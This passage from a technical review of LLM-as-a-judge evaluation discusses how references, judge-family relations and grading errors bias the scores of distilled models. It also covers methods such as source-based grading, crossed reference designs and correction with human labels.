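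The same judge, Qwen3.5-9B, graded some runs with the reference in view and others without it. Yue and Vance then scored the students on new questions by the true answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and counted how many capitals a student had known before training but now refused to give:

| Grader during training | Qwen, new questions | Llama, new questions | Known capitals Qwen refused | Known capitals Llama refused |
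|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Judge with the reference | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge without it, normal threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge without it, strict threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |
| The student's own majority answer | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |

Without the reference, the judge at its normal threshold accepted too many wrong answers, and the students never learned when to abstain. Yue and Vance raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. The judge then rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that Llama gave about former states' capitals during training, and Llama stopped answering nearly all such questions. Llama could still recall the capitals, giving the right one 94% of the time when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

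To confirm the cause, they copied the judge's verdicts at a milder threshold and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when all twelve were marked right and 90% when all twelve were marked wrong. A few wrong verdicts can therefore do lasting damage if they all concern one kind of question.

The reference prevented this damage, but it taught the students few new facts. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with an untrained one that answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. On new questions, students of the judge with the reference beat this simple rule by only 1.0 point, or about one answer in a hundred, which could be chance. The last row of the table supports the same conclusion, since rewarding a student for its own most common answer, with no outside reference, worked almost as well as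 using the answer key.

Isolated grading mistakes didn't spread to new questions either. One artificial grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After its students were trained, it accepted about 84% of their wrong answers to the training questions but only about 35% of their wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. Students did carry over the form of an answer, writing longer answers to new questions in all eight runs when a grader rewarded length.

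These results imply that a student trained by reinforcement learning to match a teacher's references should rarely repeat the teacher's scattered factual errors on a new test. The student is more likely to repeat the teacher's habits of form and its errors about whole kinds of question. Fine-tuning may behave differently, and Yue and Vance tested only small students on short answers.

Matching also has to allow for different wording. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, matching answers against a list of accepted phrases rejected 37% to 39% of correct ones. Llama, trained with this matching, learned to abstain on 70% of new questions, and its score fell from 61.1 to 59.8. When the judge graded answers against the reference during training instead, Llama's score rose to 65.1.

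A judge can pass on a preference even through unrelated text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of invented words or numbers and rewarded them using a judge that favoured a particular animal. The students' preferences shifted slightly towards that animal in 17 of 46 usable settings, but Kim and Choi detected no shift when the judge came from a different model family.

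## Choosing references and judges that do not share a source

An evaluator comparing two methods can limit the advantage of imitation before collecting any scores. Leaving out the reference removes the credit for resembling it, and using references that neither method learned from makes it less likely that one method's outputs will resemble them more than the other's. The choice of judge also matters, because a judge can favor a familiar style even without a reference.

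### Grading against the source

Many tasks come with a better standard than a reference answer. A judge can check a summary against its article, a translation against its original, and a program against its tests. If the judge grades against these alone, a candidate gains nothing from resembling a reference answer.

Gain and colleagues want source-based scoring to be the main measure of accuracy in translation, not a fallback for when there is no reference. A reference often settles something that the source leaves open. In their example, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", it is unclear whose proposal was rejected. If the human translator decided it was Mohan's, a system that kept the ambiguity will look wrong beside that reference, while one that made the same guess will look right. Only the source shows that the guess had no support.

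Gain and colleagues also discuss evidence against their position. In a 2024 study by Huang and others, GPT-3.5 compared translation systems with an accuracy of 0.891 when given only the translations and a reference, and 0.876 when also given the source. Gain and colleagues reply that the judge was better at comparing two sentences in one language than at checking meaning across two. That seems right, and GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the source is still of little use to a judge that reads the source language poorly.

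Giving the judge the source along with the reference may not be enough. In the news-summary experiment described earlier, a correct reference summary removed most of the benefit of showing the judge the article. Gain and colleagues suggest having the judge assess the translation against the source before showing it the reference, though they haven't tested this.

Source-based grading doesn't correct the judge's own preferences, so a judge related to the teacher can still favour the teacher's student. It also doesn't help with stories or open-ended advice, which have no source to check against.

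### Several references, or rewritten ones

When a task needs references, checking them for errors limits how much a student can gain from sharing its teacher's mistakes, but the student still gets credit for sharing its teacher's style. Translation research from before judge models shows how separate these two problems are.

*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) studied translation from English to German. Human translators tend to keep the word order and phrasing of the original, and a system trained on their translations does the same. The paper compared such a system with two that were also trained on ordinary German text and produced more natural translations. One used an automatic editor to polish its output, and the other used back-translation, in which a machine translates German text into English to create extra training pairs.

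They also asked linguists to rewrite the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. Raters then scored every reference for accuracy, which let them build a set from the best-rated of four references for each sentence.

| | Human translations only | With automatic editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating out of 100 | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
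| BLEU, best-rated of four references | 27.2 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| BLEU, rewritten references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Only the rewritten references ranked the three systems in the same order as the raters. The best-rated set of references scored 95.3 for accuracy, compared with 81.8 for the rewritten ones, but it still ranked the edited system last. More accurate references therefore didn't remove the advantage of the system that wrote like the translators.

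The BLEU gaps in the last row are tiny and could be due to chance. A comparison of 22 systems from the 2019 WMT competition gives better support. The rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings) rose from 0.72 with the original references to 0.79 with the rewritten ones. On the 2018 systems, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

Using several references at once helped less. Two ordinary references gave a correlation of 0.75, and adding two rewritten ones did not change it. BLEU credits a phrase that appears in any of the references, so the ordinary references still supplied most of the matches. Many of these matches were stock phrases such as ", sagte er." ("he said"), which the best system matched 28 times. That system's most frequent matches with the rewritten references were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

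The same thing could happen with a teacher's references. If the judge scores each answer against whichever reference fits best, a student keeps its full bonus for resembling its teacher, no matter how many other references there are. Averaging the scores over k references cuts the bonus to 1/k of its size, provided the other authors don't write like the teacher.

A faithful paraphrase of a wrong reference is still wrong. If a model does the rewriting, the references take on its style, so that model should be unrelated to every candidate's teacher. Freitag and colleagues' results concern BLEU, which depends on wording far more than a judge model does, so they may not carry over to judge models.

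### Exchanging the reference and reporting the shift

An evaluator can also measure the effect of the reference directly. The judge grades the same answers twice, with references from two authors, and the evaluator reports how much A's lead over B changes:

$$D = (S_A - S_B)_{\text{reference 1}} - (S_A - S_B)_{\text{reference 2}}$$

This doesn't remove any bias, but it shows whether a conclusion depends on who wrote the references.

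In Freitag and colleagues' results, Microsoft Research Asia's system led Facebook's by 46.0 to 43.6 BLEU with the original references. With the rewritten references, Facebook's led by 15.1 to 14.2, and human raters also put Facebook's first. The rewritten references lowered every score by about two-thirds, so the sizes of the two leads aren't comparable, but a change of scale wouldn't reverse the order.

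The shift can also vary within one benchmark. Gain and colleagues also tested MetricX-24, which gives better translations lower scores. Its average score was 3.2 for good translations, 12.5 when they swapped in an unrelated source, and 15.6 when they swapped in an unrelated reference. The wrong reference worsened the score more than the wrong source in 96% of cases for translations into English, but only 47% for translations out of English. The overall average does not show this difference, so evaluators should report the shift separately for each language direction or kind of task.

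A small shift is reassuring only if the two references don't favour the same candidate. In the personal-data benchmark, they did favour the same one on the Swedish labels. When AI models write the references, it is hard to confirm that they don't share a favourite without knowing whose outputs the models were trained on.

### Judges from outside both families

Excluding judges related to the teacher or the student addresses preference leakage, which changing the reference cannot fix. In the crossed study by Awuni and colleagues, the same-family lift averaged 6.7 points. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The two measures aren't the same, so this is only a comparison of scale.

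They also compared other panels with a balanced panel that had a judge from each of the four families. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Some of those differences must come from ordinary disagreement between judges, since dropping any one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes.

Checking developers' names would miss a judge like the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained on GPT-4's evaluations. Excluding judges that share a source with the references can also remove the best judges and leave a poor one.

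Awuni and colleagues offer a simple test for one kind of poor judge. Suppose a judge has a steady preference between two answers but picks its favourite only with probability p each time. When the answers swap places, it will change its choice with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

so a judge that reverses more than half its choices must be responding to the order of the answers. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of the time. An evaluator who chose it only because it was unrelated to both candidates would mostly be measuring which answer came first.

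### Do panels cancel bias or share it?

A panel of several judges should dilute any one judge's favouritism. In Awuni and colleagues' study, adding a family's own judge to the other three raises that family's average support by a quarter of its lift, which is 2.1 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama. If the panel includes a judge from each candidate's family, much of the remaining favouritism cancels out.

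But the study can't detect a preference that all four families share. It measures how far each judge departs from the others, so a style that every judge liked would look like quality. Finding a shared bias requires labels from outside the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used such labels to test nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority's choice as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

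$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. In the study of ten judges by Hossain and colleagues, the average correlation was only 0.21, which by the same formula would make them worth about 3.5.

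The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate judges with unrelated errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though finding the best judge requires human labels.

Using judges from different families barely helped. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.9.

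Some of this shared error may be legitimate disagreement with the majority. At least 80% of people chose the same label on fewer than a fifth of the items, so the judges may often have agreed on another defensible reading. But even on those clearer items, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 votes. Kohli's results show that judges from different developers make many of the same mistakes. This makes a shared preference for one teacher's style plausible but doesn't establish it, because the task involved no students or teachers.

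Adjusting judges toward their common view can't solve the problem of a shared source. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Elo ratings, which rise or fall after each comparison. It trains a small network to change how far a rating moves, partly according to how closely the two answers resemble the judge's own. The network's training target is the average rating across ten judges. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation between a judge's ratings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

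That is a large gain for individual judges, but it doesn't show that the method beats averaging the ten judges' ratings. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method can reinforce a bias that most judges share. Suppose eight of ten judges overrate a student by 5 points and two rate it fairly. The average is 4 points too high, so moving all ten judges to the average reduces the error of the eight by 1 point and makes the other two overrate the student by 4.

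### Rotating the judges

Having every judge grade every answer is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, spread the work by shuffling the questions and giving each new answer to the next judge in turn. Over the whole benchmark, each judge grades about the same number of answers, so the differences between strict and lenient judges cancel. With n questions and b judgments per question, the variance that remains, apart from differences between questions, is

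$$V_{\text{random}} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_j^2 + \sigma_e^2}{nb}, \qquad V_{\text{rotation}} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}{nb}$$

where σ_g² is the variation between a model's own answers to the same question, σ_j² is the variation between judges, and σ_e² is the remaining noise. Picking a judge at random for each answer leaves the judges' differences in the score, and rotation takes them out at no extra cost.

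Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models on MT-Bench, using five judgments per question. They measured how often each method disagreed with the full panel about which model was best:

| Method | Different winner from the full panel |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

Rotation recovers the full panel's average, including any bias the judges share. In this test, the five judges were also the five candidates, so that average includes each model's rating of itself.

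Both candidates need the same judges, and none of those judges should be related to either. In the published scores, the full panel put Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 by 0.03 points out of 10, but the three judges unrelated to either put it ahead by 0.16. The full panel's gap was smaller because GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while Gemini scored itself only 0.17 above GPT-5.2. Dropping only each model's score for itself would make the comparison worse. GPT-5.2 would then lead by 0.26, because Gemini was the most lenient judge and its scores would still count for GPT-5.2 but not for Gemini. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, but the same arithmetic applies to larger ones.

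### Hiding who wrote an answer

If an evaluator can't avoid a related judge, rewriting the answers might make their origin harder to detect. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried a very light version. Their judges compared their own answers with other models' answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each answer came with a short explanation. Another model replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, and Mahbub and Feng looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong and its rival's was right:

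| Judge | Chose the right answer, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges improved, but three still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. The evidence for this in the table is mixed, since the largest gain came from Mistral Small, which hardly ever recognised its own answers to begin with.

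The synonyms don't seem to have made the answers worse. They had much less effect on judges with no answer of their own in the comparison, and people who compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers found no difference in quality. But the method lowers accuracy when the judge's own answer is right. With those cases included, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three, by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

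Heavier rewriting backfired. When each judge paraphrased its rival's answer into the judge's own style, it chose its own wrong answer more often than before. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once the styles no longer differed. Hiding authorship can therefore weaken a preference for style, but a student that shares the judge's mistakes will still benefit from sharing them. For a fair comparison, an unrelated model should rewrite both candidates in the same way, though Mahbub and Feng did not test this.

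### A worked case: small models with different teachers

Chaganti's study of news summaries combines several of these safeguards. Two teachers with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering, labelled the same 401 articles. Chaganti then trained three copies of a small Qwen model on each teacher's outputs, using a different random seed for each copy.

The three outside judges saw the full article and the summaries under shuffled, anonymous labels, and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each summary. Chaganti kept the teachers' summaries out of the standard so that the judges wouldn't reward students for mimicking them. The teachers' own summaries went through the same grading:

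| Author of the summary | Checks passed | Faithful to the article |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek teacher | 88.6% | 96% |
| DeepSeek's students | 75.1% | 73% |
| Llama teacher | 68.8% | 96% |
| Llama's students | 56.9% | 78% |
| Small model without training | 56.3% | 70% |

The pass rate on the checks was about 18 points higher for DeepSeek's students than for Llama's. The judges had no reference, so resemblance to one can't explain the gap. The questions could still favour one teacher's style, since some concern tone or how accessible the summary is. Chaganti therefore repeated the comparison with just three questions: whether the summary was faithful, stated the article's main point and gave a concrete takeaway. The gap was still 19 points.

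DeepSeek's students scored higher overall mostly because of their takeaways. They gave a concrete takeaway in 68.5% of summaries, compared with 16.5% for Llama's students. Llama's students were slightly ahead on faithfulness, though the difference could be chance. The higher overall score therefore reflects more specific summaries, not more accurate ones, which a single quality verdict would have hidden.

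Chaganti also tested the grading by having the judges compare 30 summaries with the wrong articles, and they marked none as faithful. This rules out a judge that approves everything, but not one that misses a plausible invented detail. The judges even disagreed about the number of sentences in a summary, which a few lines of code could have counted.

The amount of source text mattered more. When the judges saw only the first 1,200 characters of each article, they rated the DeepSeek students much less faithful than the untrained model, because facts from later in the article seemed invented to them. With the full text, they rated the students less faithful only on the 22 short articles. A judge needs to see all the source text the candidates saw, or it will penalise the candidate that used more of that text.

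Excluding judges by family doesn't rule out that one of them was trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The study also scored category labels, such as an article's tone, against the panel's own majority vote, so the judges supplied the reference for those labels. No human graded any of the summaries.

### A crossed design

A direct test of imitation needs two teachers, students of each, outside judges and a set of references from each teacher. Chaganti's study already has all of these except the references.

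To run the test, an evaluator trains two students from the same base model on the same instructions, student A with the first teacher's answers and student B with the second's. Training with several random seeds is worthwhile because the accuracy of one label in Chaganti's study ranged from 12% to 58% between seeds. The teachers and students then answer a new set of questions, and an unrelated judge scores each student's answers using each teacher's answers as references. With 500 questions, each pair of students requires 2,000 judgments.

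Let L₁ be A's lead over B with the first teacher's references, and L₂ its lead with the second's. Suppose each student resembles its own teacher's references more closely than the other student does, by the same amount d. In the simple model of the score, where w is the judge's credit for resemblance,

$$L_1 = (Q_A - Q_B) + wd, \qquad L_2 = (Q_A - Q_B) - wd$$

so the average of the two leads is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them is the effect of imitation. If one teacher's references lead to harsher grading of both students, that cancels within each lead.

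| What is going on | L₁ | L₂ | Quality: (L₁ + L₂)/2 | Imitation: (L₁ − L₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only imitation | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Only better answers | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Some of each | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In this invented example, an evaluator with only the first teacher's references would see the same lead of 0.6 in all three cases and could not tell them apart. With both sets of references, the scores suggest imitation if each student wins on its own teacher's references, and quality if A wins by the same margin on both.

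Bootstrapping over the questions gives a margin of error for both quantities. If the imitation estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across questions, 500 questions give a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.2 points.

The evaluator needs to look for wrong references before scoring starts. Suppose the first teacher is right on a question, the second is wrong, and students A and B each repeat their own teacher's answer. A wins the point when the first teacher's answer is the reference, and B wins it when the second teacher's is, so the average is a tie even though only A is correct. On questions with one right answer, the evaluator can find many of these cases by checking where the teachers disagree and having an expert decide who is right. This check will miss mistakes that both teachers share.

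The calculation also assumes that the two students imitate equally. If A copies its teacher more closely than B does, part of A's imitation will count as quality. A third round of grading, against the source or with no reference, can check for this. If A's lead in that round is much smaller than the average of L₁ and L₂, unequal imitation is a likely reason.

Swapping the references cannot reveal the judge's own bias, because that bias affects model A's lead equally with either set. If the judge favors the first teacher's style, A will lead on both sets and look like the better model. A second, unrelated judge may expose the bias, but if both judges share it, only human labels can reveal it.

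## Correcting judge scores with human labels

Human raters can expose a bias that all the judges share by grading only a sample of the answers. Their grades show how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and the evaluator can then correct the judge's scores for the rest. Grading only a sample can save a lot of money. Yang and colleagues paid about 78 dollars for two judge models to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scores would have cost 5,000 to 7,500 dollars.

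### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

The two measures from medical testing also describe a judge that marks each answer right or wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If θ is the true share of right answers, the earlier formula for the score of an imperfect judge becomes

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sens} + (1 - \theta)(1 - \text{spec})$$

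Solving for θ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{spec} - 1}{\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. One of their examples is a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It would pass 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and 84% from a model that is right 90% of the time. The formula corrects these pass rates to 50% and 90%.

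In practice the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that were wrong and right. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. The denominator is small for a poor judge, so it magnifies all three.

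In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. They ranked six models by win rate and counted how often the whole ranking matched the one from the human votes, over 100 random splits of the data:

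| Judge | Share of pairs used as labels | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With few labels, the correction made GPT-4.1's ranking worse, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. For the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues checked on one Chatbot Arena model, averaging the human labels alone would have been more precise than correcting the judge's scores. But on AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels alone.

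### Why every method needs its own labels

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right. When a teacher writes the references, they also depend on who wrote the answer. In the example with 100 questions, where the judge accepts whatever matches the teacher, the rates for the two models are very different:

| | Student A | Model B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
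| Right answers that the judge accepted | 75 of 76 | 70 of 85 | 145 of 161 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejected | 9 of 24 | 14 of 15 | 23 of 39 |
| Sensitivity | 0.987 | 0.824 | 0.901 |
| Specificity | 0.375 | 0.933 | 0.590 |

With separate rates, the formula recovers the true scores:

$$\theta_A = \frac{0.90 + 0.375 - 1}{0.987 + 0.375 - 1} = 0.76, \qquad \theta_B = \frac{0.71 + 0.933 - 1}{0.824 + 0.933 - 1} = 0.85$$

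With the pooled rates, it gives about 100 for A and 61 for B. A's false lead of 19 points has grown to 39.

Pooling the judge's error rates across models cannot fix a wrong raw ranking. A correction with shared rates assumes that the judge has only shrunk the gap between the models, so it divides the raw gap by sens + spec − 1. This number lies between 0 and 1 for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, so the correction widens the gap without changing which model is ahead.

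*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting the scores with sensitivity and specificity rates shared by both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The judge graded Gemma's answers barely better than chance. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 on those answers, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's.

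Using separate rates changed the estimate to −0.2 points and avoided the earlier confident error, but the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful.

Fiedler's results for mathematics suggest that it is risky to pool the judge's error rates across models, even when a check finds no clear difference between them. The difference there was small enough to be due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A comparison therefore needs labelled answers from every method in it, including those that seem to need no checking.

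### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a different correction that makes no assumptions about how the judge goes wrong. It works in four steps:

1. The judge grades all of a model's answers.
2. Raters grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's average on that sample from the raters' average.
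4. The evaluator adds this difference to the judge's average on the remaining answers.

Suppose student A answers several thousand questions and the judge passes 90% of the answers. Raters check a random sample of 50 and pass 39, where the judge passed 46. The raters' pass rate is 14 points lower, so the corrected score is 76%. The labels alone would have given 78%, because the sample happened to contain slightly more good answers than usual. The method corrects for this by using the judge's pass rate, which was also higher on the sample (92%) than on the full set (90%).

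A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar p_{\text{rest}} - \bar p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here h̄ is the raters' average on the sample, and the two p̄ terms are the judge's averages, one on the rest of the answers and one on the sample. Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's scores. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out, so the evaluator can pick the value that gives the least noise.

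Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples even the plain method is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. The difference is considerable for the two models in the example. If raters label 100 random answers from each model, and the judge grades so many that its own averages have almost no sampling error, the standard errors in points are roughly:

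| Method | Student A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Even with the tuned version, the gap between the models has a standard error of about 4.7 points if the two models' labels come from different questions. B's true lead is 9 points, so 100 labels per model would not quite be enough to establish it.

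The labelled answers have to be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the sample has a different share of right answers from the full set under test, which may happen if the evaluator reuses old labels or picks difficult cases. Correction by sensitivity and specificity still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

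In Fiedler's biology test, the tuned method estimated that Gemma led by 14.9 points. It was the only method to identify the correct leader, but it overestimated the lead. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below the method's interval of 5.9 to 23.7. Fiedler advises evaluators to make weaker claims when the judge is this poor and not to choose an estimator because it gives the most favourable result.

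### How many labels a judge can save

The table suggests a modest saving in human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the saving usually has to be modest when the model under test is at least as good as the judge. In that case, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

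The proof rests on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible correction multiplies the value of each label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

and ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are. The result also assumes that verdicts are simply right or wrong, that the judge is right at least half the time, and that the evaluator chooses the labelled answers at random.

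In the example with 100 questions, model B meets these conditions because the judge's verdicts on B are right 84% of the time and B itself is right 85% of the time. With the best correction, 100 labels are as useful as about 155 without it. Student A doesn't meet the conditions because its accuracy of 76% is below the judge's, but 100 labels are still only as useful as about 136.

The judge's verdicts on A are also right 84% of the time, so its agreement is the same for the model it overrates and the one it underrates. Dorner and colleagues derive a limit for wrong verdicts similar to the earlier limit for wrong references. With agreement r, the raw scores reliably rank two models only if the models differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 32 points here.

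In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, combining judge scores with human labels reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies reviewed alongside these tests, adding judge scores rarely improved precision more than collecting 1.5 times as many human labels would have.

The limit on how many human labels a judge can save is higher when judging is easier than answering. For the prediction-powered method, if the judge's error rate is ε times the model's, the limit rises to a factor of 2/ε. A judge that is wrong on 5% of answers from a model that is wrong on 20% could in principle make each human label as useful as up to eight labels without the judge. Correct references can make judging easier than answering, since they let a judge mark answers that it couldn't have produced, but references from a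 teacher no better than the candidates are unlikely to do so.

### Estimating favouritism by regression

Researchers can also use human labels to measure how much a judge favours its own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used a regression that predicts a judge's score from a human rating, plus one bonus for the judge's own answers and another for answers from other models in its family. They applied it to 5,364 answers that nine models wrote in reply to 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models acted as judges.

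The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers extra credit, while two older Claude models gave almost none. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness. The effects were small, but nearly all average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were around 0.02 apart, about the size of the bias, so correcting for it could change which of the two scored higher.

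The human ratings may not have captured all the differences in quality. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28 because most answers got similar marks. If the ratings are noisy, the regression adjusts too little for quality and counts some of the remaining difference as part of the bonus. A strong model would then seem to favour itself and a weak one to mark itself down. The results partly fit this pattern.

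Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human ratings with average scores from judges outside the family, and when they controlled for length. Noise is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, though the outside judges could share some of the same preferences.

They suggest subtracting the estimated bonus from a judge's future scores. They also note that the method can measure other biases, as long as some answers can serve as controls free of the bias. An evaluator could estimate a bonus for students of the model that wrote the references, or for closeness to the reference. That would require several teachers and students, because with only one student, anything else the judge liked about its answers would count as imitation.

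### What the raters can see

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If raters see the teacher's reference while grading, their labels can have the same reference bias as the judge's scores, and the correction will then leave that bias in place.

If the raters in the example simply mark answers against the teacher's, they agree with the judge every time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity then both appear to be 1, and the formula returns the raw scores of 90 and 71. If a wrong reference misleads the raters only half the time, the corrected scores are 83 for A and 78 for B, so A, the worse model, still scores higher. More labels from these raters would narrow the interval without removing the error.

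Raters should therefore work from the task or the source, without the reference. Translation raters need to read both languages, and raters of factual questions need to look up the answers. This makes labels more expensive, and can make them noisier if the raters know less than the reference's author did. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) recommends that evaluators report how reliable the human labels are, alongside the size and direction of the judge's bias. As with judges, agreement among raters is weaker evidence if they all used the same reference.
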